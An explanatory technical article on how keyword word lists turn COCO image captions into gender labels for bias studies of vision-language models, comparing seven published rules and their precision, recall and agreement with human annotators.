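# Keyword word lists for finding gendered language in image-caption datasets: how they select samples and where they miss

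## COCO captions and why researchers search them for gendered words

A gender word list is a fixed set of words, such as "man", "woman", "he" and "her", that a program searches for in photo captions. Researchers who measure gender bias in AI systems that handle images use these lists to sort pictures. If a picture's captions contain "woman" and no masculine word, the program labels the picture as showing a woman. If they contain only neutral words such as "person" or "surfer", the picture usually gets no gender label and is left out of the measurement. Much of this work uses one dataset, Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO), which contains photographs and captions but doesn't record the gender of the people shown. In this literature, "gender" means the gender a viewer perceives, nearly always in two categories.

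### The photographs and their captions

COCO began as a dataset for teaching computers to find objects in ordinary scenes. For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected 328,000 photographs, mainly from Flickr, where amateurs upload their pictures. They searched mostly for pairs of things ("dog + car"), because a search for "dog" alone tends to return one large dog in the middle of the frame. The pictures are cluttered, with 7.7 labelled objects on average, and many of the objects, including people, are small or partly hidden.

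To decide which objects to label, the team combined earlier lists with frequent words for visible things, and asked several children aged four to eight to name what they saw around them. This gave 272 candidates. The team voted on them and kept 91, of which the 2014 release covers 80. They wanted the names people ordinarily use, so they chose "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd". The final list includes "person", but "man" and "woman" were not even among the 272 candidates, which included "aardvark" and "jetpack". In the training and validation photographs of the first release, workers traced the outlines of nearly 270,000 people by hand, all labelled "person".

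Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected the captions in a separate effort, described in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gathered five independent captions for each photograph, which came to 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images and 202,520 for the 40,504 validation images. The short instructions told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details, and avoid giving people proper names or guessing what anyone might say. None of the instructions concerned gender, so a worker describing a woman on a surfboard could write "woman", "surfer" or "person" and still follow them.

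### Three tests that need pictures sorted by gender

A vision-language model is a program trained on images and text together that can relate one to the other. The survey *Exploring the Frontier of Vision-Language Models* (2024) divides these models into those that match or interpret images and text, those that take in both and write text, and those that can also produce images. CLIP, a much-studied OpenAI model, converts a picture and a sentence into two long lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. The newer large models are chatbot-style language models extended to accept pictures. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) lists three tasks on which earlier studies had found social bias: writing captions, finding images for a text query, and answering questions about a picture.

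In the captioning test, a model describes a photograph and researchers check the gender it states. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows an ordinary captioning model getting the gender wrong, presumably because it relied on a laptop in the scene rather than the person using it. The paper's error rate counts captions that mix up men and women, but not captions that use only "person". Researchers must know which photographs show men and which show women before they can count these errors.

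Retrieval works the other way round, with the model ranking a collection of images by how well they fit a typed query that leaves gender open. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, tried "a person is cooking" and found women in only two of the top ten pictures. For each query, they count the returned images labelled male (M) and female (W) and compute (M − W) / (M + W), which runs from −1 (only women) through 0 (balance) to 1 (only men). They then average over all queries. CLIP scored about 0.26 on COCO test sets of 1,000 images, or roughly 63 pictures of men for every 37 of women. Every image that the search might return needs a gender label in advance, because unlabelled images count toward neither M nor W.

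In question answering, researchers use the labels for a different purpose, to test whether a model answers correctly as often for pictures of women as for pictures of men. The labels only define the two groups, and the answer to a question such as "Is this person sitting or standing?" says nothing about gender. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) used the same method as for captions but searched the questions for gendered words. This gave 20,000 questions about men, 9,498 about women and 18,549 neutral ones in one widely used validation set. Xiang and colleagues also sort by words in the question, but then replace "man" or "woman" with "person" before giving the question to the model, so that it cannot get the gender from the text.

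### The case for using captions

The practice of deriving gender labels from COCO captions goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They wanted to know which objects appear more often with men than with women, and whether a trained recognition model exaggerates the difference. COCO's 80 object types don't distinguish men from women, so they searched for the words "man" and "woman" in the five captions that came with each picture. In their data, snowboards, boats and tennis rackets appeared more often with men, while knives, forks and spoons appeared more often with women. The trained model exaggerated the difference for about two thirds of the objects.

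Instead of searching captions for keywords, researchers can pay people to label the photographs. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021; a different Zhao from the 2017 paper) paid workers $10 an hour to judge the gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in 15,762 validation photographs. Three workers judged each person, for a total of about 85,000 assessments. The project needed approval from an ethics board. To catch careless work, the team added five pictures with agreed answers to each batch of 50, drawn from a stock of 57. The labels still don't cover the training set or people who appeared too small in the frame.

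A keyword search, by contrast, costs almost nothing. The captions are already public, and anyone who applies the same list and rule gets the same labels. The search also scales. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) searched the captions of all 118,287 images in COCO's 2017 training set and obtained 30,541 male images and 11,781 female ones. The remaining 75,965, or 64 percent, are undefined images, whose captions contain either no listed gendered word or words for both genders. The share is this high partly because many COCO images show buses, giraffes and other things with no person in sight. The count does not separate those images from photographs of people whose gender no caption writer mentioned.

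Researchers can also use the same word list across different captioned datasets. Cabello and colleagues worked with several datasets, of which only COCO had human-annotated gender labels. They knew that these labels often differed from the ones derived from captions, but they used the captions so that they could apply the same rule to every dataset. This is a reasonable choice for comparing datasets, but it doesn't make the labels correct.

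Smith and colleagues also defend the quality of the labels, writing that the procedure "gives high precision" because it rejects any ambiguous sample. They concede "lower recall", which they attribute to causes such as misspelled words in the captions and rarer gendered terms missing from the list. A spell-checker or a longer list could fix these problems. Their examples don't include captions where the worker saw a woman but wrote "surfer", which a list of gendered words would miss however long it was.

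Researchers still use this method. *MASS* (2025), a study of image-text matching, infers gender from the words in COCO captions and treats this as the conventional setup. Other recent work relies partly or entirely on human judgement. *BioPro* (2025) uses COCO's human-annotated labels, including 3,410 images marked "unsure", and Xiang and colleagues keep a COCO image only if its caption-derived and human-annotated labels agree.

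### Precision, recall and selection bias

Whether "high precision" is enough depends on what the terms measure. In an invented set of ten photographs, five show one man each and five show one woman each, and any viewer would readily state the person's gender when asked. Some of the photographs have captions that contain a gendered word, and the others do not.

| Photographs | What viewers perceive | Word in the captions | Label from the word list |
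|---|---|---|---|
| 3 office workers | man | "man" | male |
| 2 cooks | woman | "woman" | female |
| 1 snowboarder | woman | "man" | male (wrong) |
| 2 surfers | man | "surfer" | none |
| 2 surfers | woman | "surfer" | none |

Precision is the share of labelled images whose label is right. Five of the six labelled images have the right label, so precision is 5/6, or 83 percent. Recall is the share of images needing a label that get the right one. All ten images need a label and five get the right one, so recall is 50 percent. If the list had also left the snowboarder unlabelled, precision would have risen to 100 percent and recall would have stayed at 50 percent. A cautious rule can therefore reach perfect precision while leaving half the images unlabelled.

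The losses in the example are not random, because every image without a label shows a surfer. Random losses, even of half the pictures, would matter little to a researcher with 100,000 images. Suppose a captioning model calls every surfer a man and gets everyone else right. Across all ten photographs, it misidentifies two of the five women and none of the men, a gap of 40 percentage points. On the six that remain, it makes no errors, even after someone corrects the snowboarder's label. This is selection bias, an error caused by systematic differences between the images kept and those dropped. Precision measures only the images kept, so it doesn't reveal this bias. Recall shows how much is missing, but researchers can't tell from one overall figure which kinds of picture are missing.

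### Identity, perception and mention

The example is based on the assumption that the right answer is what viewers perceive. In this literature, "gender" can refer to three different facts, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

COCO has no information about how the people in its photographs would describe their own gender. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody asked them, and conclude that their labels describe outward appearance only. Cabello and colleagues likewise call the captions proxies for outward appearance. Wang and colleagues write that gender in their study "refers to biological sex", but their procedure does not support that description, because their COCO labels come from words that crowd workers chose.

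The workers in 2021 reported the gender they perceived, which Zhao and colleagues note may differ from the person's identity. Workers could also answer "unsure", which was the majority's answer for 26.6 percent of the people in the photographs. When workers contradicted each other, the person was most often a child, had an obscured face, or had features at odds with gender stereotypes, such as a woman with short hair.

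A caption records what its writer chose to mention. Writers can leave out a gender they perceived, as with the surfers. They can also state one that the picture doesn't confirm. Burns and colleagues observed this in COCO, where a snowboarder under heavy clothing is called a "man". A keyword search treats that guess the same as a description of someone whose face is in plain view. Caption-derived labels and human-annotated labels therefore measure different things, and some disagreement between them would remain even if every worker were careful and every word list complete.

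How often five captions make up for one writer's omission depends partly on how likely each writer is to mention gender. Chen and colleagues modelled word choice in general with a single number p, the probability that a writer uses a given word when the thing it names is in the picture. It is high for "elephant" and low for adjectives such as "bright". If each writer independently mentions gender with probability p, the chance that none of the five does is (1 − p)⁵, or about 3 percent at p = 0.5. But the model deliberately ignores differences between pictures, which matter most here. If p is 0.9 for half of the photographs, say office portraits, and 0.1 for the other half, say surfers at a distance, the average is still 0.5, but about 30 percent of the photographs have no gendered word in any caption, and practically all of those show surfers.

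## The word lists and the rules that turn captions into labels

A program that labels COCO images from their captions goes through up to six steps:

1. It converts the five captions to lower case and splits them into words.
2. It looks up each word in a masculine list and a feminine list.
3. It counts the captions that contain a listed word. If enough of them do (the caption threshold), the image gets that gender as its label.
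4. It drops the image if the captions contain words from both lists (the conflict rule).
5. It removes images that show more than one person.
6. It removes images from the larger group, usually the men, until the two groups are the same size.

All seven versions compared below include the lookup and the conflict rule. They differ in their word lists and thresholds, and some skip the last two steps.

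### Matching whole words

Even a small mistake in either of the first two steps can change labels. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2021) prints the five captions of a COCO photograph of a snowboarder. One begins "A man riding a snow board", another begins "A Man on large open area", and the other three contain no gendered word. A program that searches for "man" without first converting the captions to lower case finds it only in the first of these. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which studies visual cues that correlate with gender, requires a gendered word in two of the five captions, so one match would not be enough. Its method converts the captions to lower case and therefore labels this photograph male.

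A worse mistake is to search for strings of letters instead of whole words. "Woman" contains "man", "women" contains "men", and "female" contains "male". If a program searches for the substrings "man" and "woman", every caption containing "woman" matches both, the conflict rule drops the image, and no image gets the label female. Longer lists produce more false matches: "person" contains "son", "this" contains "his", "brother" contains "her", and "tractor" contains "actor". Xiang and colleagues avoid them by splitting the text into words before matching. This step also has to strip punctuation, or "man." at the end of a sentence will not match "man".

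Whole-word matching still ignores what a word refers to. "Queen" is on Xiang and colleagues' feminine list, so a caption about a queen bed would count as feminine. With any list that includes pronouns, "a dog and his ball" counts as masculine, even if the picture shows no person.

### The seven lists

The oldest word list contains only "man" and "woman". In 2017, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues labelled an image if any of its captions contained either word, and Burns and colleagues used the same rule. Later papers added plurals and words for children, and some also added pronouns and words for relatives and jobs. The table pairs each masculine word with its feminine counterpart.

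| Paper | Words searched for | Captions needed | Further filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, 2017 | man/woman | 1 of 5 | Leaves out object types seen fewer than 100 times with a man or woman |
| Burns and colleagues, 2018 | man/woman | 1 of 5 | Random 500 images per gender for a balanced test set |
| Tang and colleagues, 2021 | man/woman, men/women, boy/girl, brother/sister, son/daughter, husband/wife, boyfriend/girlfriend | 1 of 5 | One person per image; 500 images per gender, chosen to balance objects |
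| Dora Zhao and colleagues, 2021 | man/woman, men/women, male/female, males/females, boy/girl, boys/girls, gentleman/lady, gentlemen/ladies | Several thresholds compared | At least one person larger than 5,500 pixels |
| Meister and colleagues, 2022 | The same eight pairs | 2 of 5 | None |
| Smith and colleagues, 2023 | man/woman, men/women, male/female, boy/girl, boys/girls, gentleman/lady, father/mother, husband/wife, boyfriend/girlfriend, brother/sister, son/daughter, he/she, him/her, his/hers | 1 of 5 (captions joined) | Fewer male images in a balanced version |
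| Xiang and colleagues, 2026 | General: man/woman, men/women, male/female, boy/girl, boys/girls, gentleman/lady, gentlemen/ladies, guy, guys, dude, dudes. Family: father/mother, son/daughter, brother/sister, brothers/sisters, husband/wife, uncle/aunt, boyfriend/girlfriend, groom/bride. Jobs and titles: actor/actress, waiter/waitress, chairman/chairwoman, policeman/policewoman, policemen/policewomen, prince/princess, emperor/queen, emperors/queens. Pronouns: he/she, him and his/her and hers, himself/herself. Also: pregnant | 1 of 5 | One person per image; human-annotated label must agree; equal groups for testing |

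Even the longest list covers male and female words unevenly. It has "queen" but not "king", and "guy" and "dude" but no informal word for a woman. "Guy" is missing from the other six lists, although COCO's caption writers use it. Tang and colleagues' list lacks "lady", which also occurs in the captions.

Tang and colleagues found that the two original words, "man" and "woman", account for more than 60 percent of the gendered words in COCO captions. A list of only these two words probably misses a smaller share of images than of words, because one "man" in an image's five captions is enough to label it. The images it misses are mostly pictures of children. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, prints the captions for a photo of a mural. Three of them mention a "boy", one a "child" and one a "person". The two-word list matches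 none of these words, while all the longer lists match "boy" as masculine.

Rare words matter much less. Tang and colleagues removed words that occur fewer than ten times in the training captions. Each of these words can affect at most nine images, so removing it has little effect. Smith and colleagues' account of their missing labels suggests adding unusual terms as one remedy, but terms this rare would improve recall substantially only if hundreds of them were missing.

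Burns and colleagues report that, when they trained a captioning model, fuller word lists gave similar results to "man" and "woman" alone, so they kept the single words. They covered the person in each photograph and penalised the model for any difference between the probabilities it gave to masculine and feminine words, which should be equal when the person is hidden. Their result concerns the trained model's performance, and it doesn't show which images a longer list would add or remove in labelling.

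A pronoun can indicate gender when the noun doesn't. One COCO caption writer described a "person" sitting at a desk "with a television behind him". Smith and colleagues' list and Xiang and colleagues' list both match "him", while the other five lists match nothing in that caption. The pronoun doesn't change any label, because three other writers called the same person a man. It would have determined the label if all the other writers had written "person".

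### Thresholds and conflicts

With a threshold of one, a single writer can decide the label. Smith and colleagues in effect use this threshold, because they join the five captions into one paragraph and look for listed words anywhere in it. They label 25.8 percent of the COCO 2017 training images male, 9.9 percent female and 64.2 percent undefined, so men make up about 72 percent of the images labelled male or female. The 5,000 validation images are similar, at 25.5 percent male, 10.8 percent female and 63.7 percent undefined. Meister and colleagues found a similar share of men, 69.2 percent, using the 2014 captions, a shorter list and a higher threshold.

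Meister and colleagues chose a threshold of two because, by their account, the resulting labels match human-annotated ones 85.4 percent of the time. A higher threshold protects against one writer's slip, but it also removes images, and it removes far more of some kinds than of others. If each writer again mentions gender independently with probability p, the chance that at least two of the five do so is

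1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

For office portraits with p = 0.9, the chance of a label stays above 99.9 percent under the higher threshold, so almost none of them lose their labels. For distant surfers with p = 0.1, the chance falls from 41 percent to 8 percent. The higher threshold mostly removes images of people whose gender few writers mention.

The conflict rule deals with two different situations. In the first, the picture shows a man and a woman, and the captions mention both. Bhargava counted 6,282 COCO captions that contain both a masculine and a feminine singular word, and about half of them use a phrase such as "a man and a woman". Dropping these images makes sense, since no single gender label would fit them.

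In the other situation, the image shows one person and the writers disagree. Bhargava found 615 such images among the training images in which every caption describes a single person. In 77 of them, four writers used a feminine word and one used a masculine word. In 47, four used a masculine word and one used a feminine word. A majority vote would label all 124 images, but the conflict rule removes them all. If the majority is usually right, the rule removes more pictures of women than of men from this group, even though COCO has far more images labelled male.

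The order in which a program applies the conflict rule and the threshold can change an image's label. Suppose four captions say "man" and one says "woman". If the program first applied a threshold of two to each gender, "woman" would fall short and it would label the image male. Meister and colleagues discard any image whose captions contain both male and female words, so a single "woman" removes the image however high the threshold is.

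Lengthening the list also creates conflicts between female and male words. A two-word list labels "a woman reading to her son" female. With family words added, the caption matches both "woman" and "son", so the image is dropped. A researcher who adds words to improve recall will therefore gain some images and lose others, and the total number of labels doesn't show how many were gained and how many were lost.

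### Keeping images with one person

A label derived from captions applies to the whole image, but the bias test usually concerns one person in it. If the captions describe a man at a market stall, the image is labeled male, even if half the customers behind him are women. Tang and colleagues remove images with more than one person to make their labels more accurate. Smith and colleagues do so only for a later experiment, in which they edit the person in the photograph.

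Researchers can count people in COCO images without using the captions, because the dataset already has a box around each person. Xiang and colleagues keep images with exactly one such box. This is more reliable than counting from text, but it excludes a picture of a tennis player in front of a few visible spectators, even if all five captions describe only the player. Bhargava's filter for a set of training pictures relies on the captions instead. It keeps images in which every caption mentions just one person, and then uses the largest person in the frame.

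Not all datasets come with boxes, so for Densely Captioned Images, a collection of 7,805 pictures with long descriptions, Xiang and colleagues detect groups with a second word list. It contains plurals from the gendered lists, such as "men" and "sisters", together with "people", "couple", "crowd", "group", "team", "family", "pair", "duo" and "trio". The program removes any image with a match. It then derives one gender from the short description and one from the longer description, and keeps the image only if the two agree. This leaves 371 images, fewer than one in twenty. Some of the removals must be accidental, since "a man with a pair of skis" contains "pair" and "a couple of dogs" contains "couple".

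### Making the groups equal

The last step corrects for the surplus of men, which is enough by itself to produce a bias score in a retrieval test. Smith and colleagues had a program return random images from the COCO validation set and scored the top ten with the measure (M − W) / (M + W). The average was 0.40, close to the 0.41 expected from the label counts, (1,275 − 539) / (1,275 + 539). After they removed male images until the groups were equal, the random program scored 0.00.

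Burns and colleagues picked 500 images of each gender at random, so objects such as snowboards can still appear more often with men in their balanced set. Tang and colleagues tried to correct for this. For each of COCO's 80 object types, they computed the share of labelled images with that object that show a man. The average in the training data was 0.65. They then picked 500 test images per gender, one at a time, so that each object would appear about equally often with men and with women, which lowered the average to 0.52. For a second test set, they collected combinations that are rare in training, such as women with skateboards.

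Balancing discards many images because the larger group must be cut to the size of the smaller one. A balanced version of Smith and colleagues' validation labels can contain at most 539 images per gender out of 5,000. Xiang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their labelled COCO images as examples to show the models and balanced the rest, which left 1,065 of each gender. Judging by their published counts, they discarded about 1,090 correctly filtered images of men to reach that balance.

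### What the neutral words are for

Several papers also list neutral words, which never give an image a gender label. One purpose is to recognise captions that mention a person without stating a gender. Tang and colleagues list "people", "person", "human" and "baby", and Xiang and colleagues replace "baby" with "child". Such a list can separate some photographs of people from photographs of buses, all of which Smith and colleagues' rule labels undefined. But neither list includes "surfer", "snowboarder" or "chef". If all five captions for a photograph use words like these instead, the lists are not enough to identify it as a photograph of a person.

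Bhargava used neutral words to label a third class of images for training a program to classify people as male, female or unclear. The word "person" in a single caption is weak evidence that the gender is unclear, since some writers avoid gendered words even when they can see the gender. Bhargava therefore required a neutral word from at least four of the five writers. This gave 2,819 training images labelled unclear, alongside 14,620 labelled male and 7,243 labelled female.

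The other purpose of word lists is to remove gender from a text. Researchers rewrite COCO captions this way to make queries for retrieval tests. Smith and colleagues add a neutral word to each pair on their list: "man" and "woman" become "person", "boy" and "girl" become "child", "father" and "mother" become "parent", and "his" becomes "their". They can also use the list to swap genders, by exchanging "he" and "she".

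Replacing gendered words is hard in English because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". Smith and colleagues pair it with "him" and "them". A program that followed their list literally would change "a woman brushes her teeth" to "a person brushes them teeth". Their example has "their teeth", so the program must do more than look up words in the list. Xiang and colleagues avoid such problems in their question-answering test by discarding questions with words that are hard to replace, including "him", "mother" and "policeman".

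Bhargava instead replaced gendered pronouns with "it" and "its", and changed "boy", "girl" and "guy" to "youngster" to preserve the difference in age. Mechanical replacement also turns "a man and woman" into "a person and person", where most people would write "two people".

Tang and colleagues use replacement to train a captioning model. The model writes a caption, and they find the part of the picture it relied on for the gendered word. They cover that part and train the model on the covered picture, with "person" or "child" replacing the gendered word in the caption. The model should learn to write a neutral word when the picture shows no evidence of gender.

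The rest of a caption can still hint at gender after its gendered words are replaced. Smith and colleagues trained a text classifier to guess the gender label from neutralised captions alone. It reached an AUC of 78.0 percent, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen male example above a randomly chosen female one. Random guessing would give 50 percent. A query with no gendered words can therefore still resemble captions written mostly about men.

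### Two photographs under each rule

Bhargava prints all five captions for each of two photographs, one of a child in school uniform and one of a figure sitting by the water with a red umbrella. The longer captions are shortened here.

| Caption | Child in school uniform | Figure with red umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A young child dressed nicely …" | "A person holding a red umbrella …" |
| 2 | "A young girl in a school uniform …" | "a person sitting on a bench …" |
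| 3 | "A little boy in a school uniform …" | "A woman sits on a beach …" |
| 4 | "Young boy wearing coat and tie …" | "A woman holding a red umbrella …" |
| 5 | "a little girl is dressed in a uniform …" | "Lone woman with umbrella …" |

For the child, two writers chose "girl", two chose "boy" and one chose "child". For the figure with the umbrella, three chose "woman" and two chose "person". The shortened parts contain no other gendered words.

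| Rule | Child in school uniform | Figure with red umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, 2017 | No listed word, no label | Female |
| Burns and colleagues | No listed word, no label | Female |
| Tang and colleagues | Conflict, dropped | Female, if no one else is in the picture |
| Dora Zhao and colleagues, 2021, eight pairs | Conflict, dropped | Female at a threshold of up to three, if the figure is large enough |
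| Meister and colleagues | Conflict, dropped | Female |
| Smith and colleagues | Words for both genders, undefined | Female |
| Xiang and colleagues | Conflict, dropped | Female, if there is one person box and the human-annotated label is also female |

Every rule excludes the child, but for different reasons. The two-word list contains neither "boy" nor "girl", so the program finds no match. The longer lists contain both words, so the program finds conflicting matches. Smith and colleagues label both outcomes "undefined", so a researcher who sees only that label can't tell whether the caption writers avoided mentioning gender or disagreed about it.

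The umbrella photograph passes every text-based test because three captions mention one gender and none mentions the other. Yet Bhargava chose it, like the photograph of the child, as a case in which the picture doesn't show the person's gender. The caption writers disagreed about the child but happened to agree about the person with the umbrella, and a conflict rule or a caption threshold can check only whether captions agree. Of the seven rules, only Xiang and colleagues' also uses answers from people who were shown the picture and asked about gender. It drops the photograph if they answered "unsure".

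## Comparisons of word-list labels with human annotation

A program that reads only captions can't check them against the pictures, so researchers have to compare its labels with the answers of people who looked at the pictures to find out how often the labels are wrong. In 2021, Dora Zhao and colleagues did this for a large part of COCO's validation set and found that about 66 percent of the labels were right. Tang and colleagues did it the same year for a sample of 400 images and found that 92 to 95 percent were right. Much of the gap comes from pictures that don't clearly show one gender.

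### From people to image labels

Workers in the larger study judged individual people rather than whole pictures. They saw a photograph with a blue box around one person and labelled that person's gender as "male", "female" or "unsure". They were told to choose "unsure" if the person was too small or unclear. Zhao and colleagues had already left out everyone whose box covered fewer than 5,500 pixels, roughly a square of 74 by 74, because they didn't expect workers to be able to judge smaller figures. This left 28,315 people in 15,762 of the 40,504 validation photographs.

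Three workers judged each person's gender, and the majority answer became the label. If there was no majority, or if the workers gave contradictory genders, the label was "no consensus". The labels were 47.4 percent male, 23.7 percent female, 26.6 percent unsure and 2.2 percent no consensus.

Captions describe whole photographs, so the team also needed one label per image. They gave each image the label of the person with the largest box, on the assumption that captions mainly refer to that person. But if the second-largest box contained someone of the other gender and was more than half the size of the largest, they labelled the image "both". For example, a photograph of a man with a woman behind him is labelled male if her box is 40 percent the size of his, and "both" if it is 60 percent.

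By this rule, 47.4 percent of the images were labeled male and 21.0 percent female, a total of 10,780 images. *BioPro*, which reuses the labels, counts another 3,410 images as "unsure", for reasons such as an obstructed view or a person seen from behind. That leaves about 1,570 images that show both genders or on which the workers reached no consensus.

### What the two-word rule got right

Zhao and colleagues compared these image labels with those from the 2017 two-word rule, which had labelled 5,413 images. The paper gives percentages for most of the outcomes, and the approximate counts below are calculated from them.

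| Outcome | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods give the same gender | 3,591 | 66.3% of the 5,413 |
| The methods give opposite genders | about 76 | 1.4% of the 5,413 |
| The rule gives a gender, but the image can't reliably be given one | about 1,746 | 32.3% of the 5,413 |
| The annotators give a gender, but the rule gives none | about 7,113 | 66.0% of the 10,780 |

Recall is 3,591 / 10,780, or 33 percent. Precision is 3,591 / 5,413, or 66 percent, if labels on images without one clear gender count as errors. But where both methods assign a gender, they agree on 3,591 of about 3,667 images, or 98 percent.

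The rule therefore seldom labels a woman as a man, or the reverse. For every image on which it swaps the gender, it labels about 23 that should have no single label and leaves unlabeled about 94 that should have one. Smith and colleagues expected the conflict rule to give high precision. The two-word rule also includes the conflict rule, but nearly a third of the two-word rule's labels went to images that Zhao and colleagues considered impossible to label reliably.

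Some of those 1,746 images show several people of different genders, but the captions mention only one of them. In others the person is too small, which can include people below the 5,500-pixel limit whom no worker judged. An image of a distant skier described as a "man" may therefore count against the rule even if the skier is a man. The published percentage doesn't separate these cases from captions in which the writer guessed the person's gender.

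Many of the 7,113 missed images presumably have captions that use a neutral word, or a gendered word such as "boy", "lady" or "men" that the two-word list lacks. Other captions mention two people. If a man stands in front and a woman appears much smaller behind him, the image-label rule labels the picture male, but the word-list rule drops it when the caption mentions "a man and a woman". This counts as a miss, although the caption is accurate and dropping the image is sensible.

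The number 5,413 also seems low. It is 13 percent of the 40,504 validation photographs, whereas Smith and colleagues labelled 36 percent of their 5,000 validation images. Their longer word list explains part of the difference but probably not all of it, since "man" and "woman" make up most of the gendered words in COCO captions. The 2017 study also left out some types of object, so its labels may not cover every photograph with "man" or "woman" in a caption. If that is the reason, a new search for the same two words would have a recall above 33 percent.

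### Longer lists, higher thresholds and larger people

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the rule in three ways. They labelled only images with at least one person box larger than 5,500 pixels, extended the list from two words to 16, and varied how many of the five captions had to mention a gender. These changes significantly increased both the number of correctly labelled images and the accuracy of the labels, but the team still judged every version "inaccurate and/or incomplete".

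The size limit improves accuracy without any change to the words, because it removes images in which the annotators had judged nobody, where no word-list label could have counted as right. By this standard it does not lower recall either, since the removed images have no human-annotated label to match. It also removes distant figures of either gender, and probably a larger share of the pictures of men. Meister and colleagues found that people labelled male take up 13 percent of the image on average in COCO's training set, against 18 percent for people labelled female.

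A longer word list mainly improves recall, although it also creates more conflicts, and the additional images can be harder to judge. Children were among the people the annotators disagreed about most often, so an image whose captions mention a "boy" may be labeled "no consensus" in the human annotations.

Raising the threshold makes the labels more accurate but reduces their number. A longer word list can recover some of the lost labels by giving more captions a chance to match. Meister and colleagues later combined a higher threshold with a longer list. They report 85.4 percent agreement with human annotators, a figure they credit to Zhao and colleagues' comparison. It does not measure how many images the rule leaves out.

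### Why a smaller check gave 92 and 95 percent

Tang and colleagues tested the labels produced by their word list and one-person filter on a random sample of 200 images labelled female and 200 labelled male. Three evaluators looked at each image and chose "women", "men", "women & men" or "discard", which was for images with no person or where they couldn't tell the gender. The majority answer matched the label for 92 percent of the images labelled female and 95 percent of those labelled male.

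With samples of this size, each percentage has a margin of error of three or four points. The difference between 92% and 95% could easily be due to chance, so the check doesn't establish that labels for women are less reliable.

The evaluators rejected 26 labels in all. Tang and colleagues report that most of the conflicts arose where the evidence of gender was vague or hidden, and that COCO's caption writers tend to rely on context or stereotypes in such cases. In their example, two caption writers called a masked snowboarder a "man", but the evaluators chose "discard".

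The published figures measure different things:

| Result | Rule | Images compared | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.3% | "man" or "woman" in one caption | All 5,413 labelled images | Opposite gender, both genders, unclear or too small |
| 98% | The same | About 3,667 images to which both methods give a gender | Opposite gender only |
| 85.4% | One of 16 words in two captions | Labelled images, as cited by Meister and colleagues | Any mismatch with the annotators |
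| 92% and 95% | Tang and colleagues' list, one caption, one person | 400 labelled images | Opposite gender, both genders or unclear |

The one-person filter explains part of the gap between 66 percent and Tang and colleagues' results. It removes most pictures that show both a man and a woman, where the two-word rule can fail even when the captions are accurate. The reference standards also differ. Tang and colleagues' evaluators could assign a gender to a small figure if they could make it out, while the other study had no labels for anyone below its size limit. Both studies counted vague images as errors, which is why their precision is below the 98 percent found when such images are excluded.

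None of this makes the 92 and 95 percent figures wrong, but they are evidence only about precision, because Tang and colleagues drew all 400 images from those their rule had already labelled.

### Whether the errors matter

Meister and colleagues infer from the 85.4 percent that label noise "does not significantly affect our results". Zhao and colleagues are more cautious after their own comparison and warn against deriving gender automatically. The two papers share three authors, Dora Zhao, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, but use the labels for different purposes.

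Meister and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier could predict the gender label from limited information, such as the average colour of a picture. They measured success by AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5. Suppose that a share *a* of the images labelled female really belong with the male ones, and a share *b* of those labelled male belong with the female ones. If these errors are random, the measured value is

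measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

If 2 percent of each group is swapped, a true AUC of 0.60 appears as 0.596. If 14.6 percent of each group were swapped, far more than the evidence suggests, it would appear as 0.571. Random errors pull the result towards chance, so they can't create a false difference between the groups. Meister and colleagues mostly claim that the classifier does better than chance, and random errors make that claim conservative.

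Some errors in captions are systematic. If a writer calls a masked figure a "man" because of the snowboard, a classifier that associates snowboards with men will reproduce the label. The classifier is then scored as correct for matching the writer's guess, which can make the measured AUC too high. An overall agreement of 85.4 percent can't rule this out, because it doesn't show which pictures have the mismatches.

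A second dataset, OpenImages, gives Meister and colleagues better support for their conclusion because its gender labels come from human annotators instead of captions. Average colour alone predicted the gender labels with an AUC of 58.0 percent on COCO and 59.1 percent on OpenImages, and caption writers' guesses can't explain the OpenImages result. When a rectangle covered the person, the AUC was 70.8 percent on COCO and 63.1 percent on OpenImages. Caption writers guessing gender from context might contribute to that gap, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

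A test that depends on each picture's label is more exposed to unsupported labels. If the reference label for the masked snowboarder is "man", a captioning model that writes "man" is marked correct, even though it made the same unsupported guess as the caption writers. The more cautious "person" earns no credit. For this use, Zhao and colleagues' warning seems to me only partly right, because people can replace the labels or the researcher can remove the vague pictures by hand.

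### Two ways of measuring gender

The disagreement over error rates stems from a question about what the labels measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, the abstract property a researcher wants to measure, and its operationalisation, the procedure that turns observations into a measurement of it. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and using income to represent it is one operationalisation. They argue that many harms in computer systems come from treating the two as the same. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) extends the point to inferred demographic attributes, where the distinction is easily obscured.

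Zhao and colleagues apply an argument from Jacobs and Wallach, who don't discuss image captions, to their own results. They conclude that caption-derived and human-annotated labels operationalise gender differently. The annotators answered a direct question about one person, while the caption writers were free to leave gender out.

In one of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, some American hospital systems used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Costs depend on access to care as well as need, so patients with equal needs but unequal access got different scores. Similarly, word-list labels depend partly on whether the caption writer chose to mention gender.

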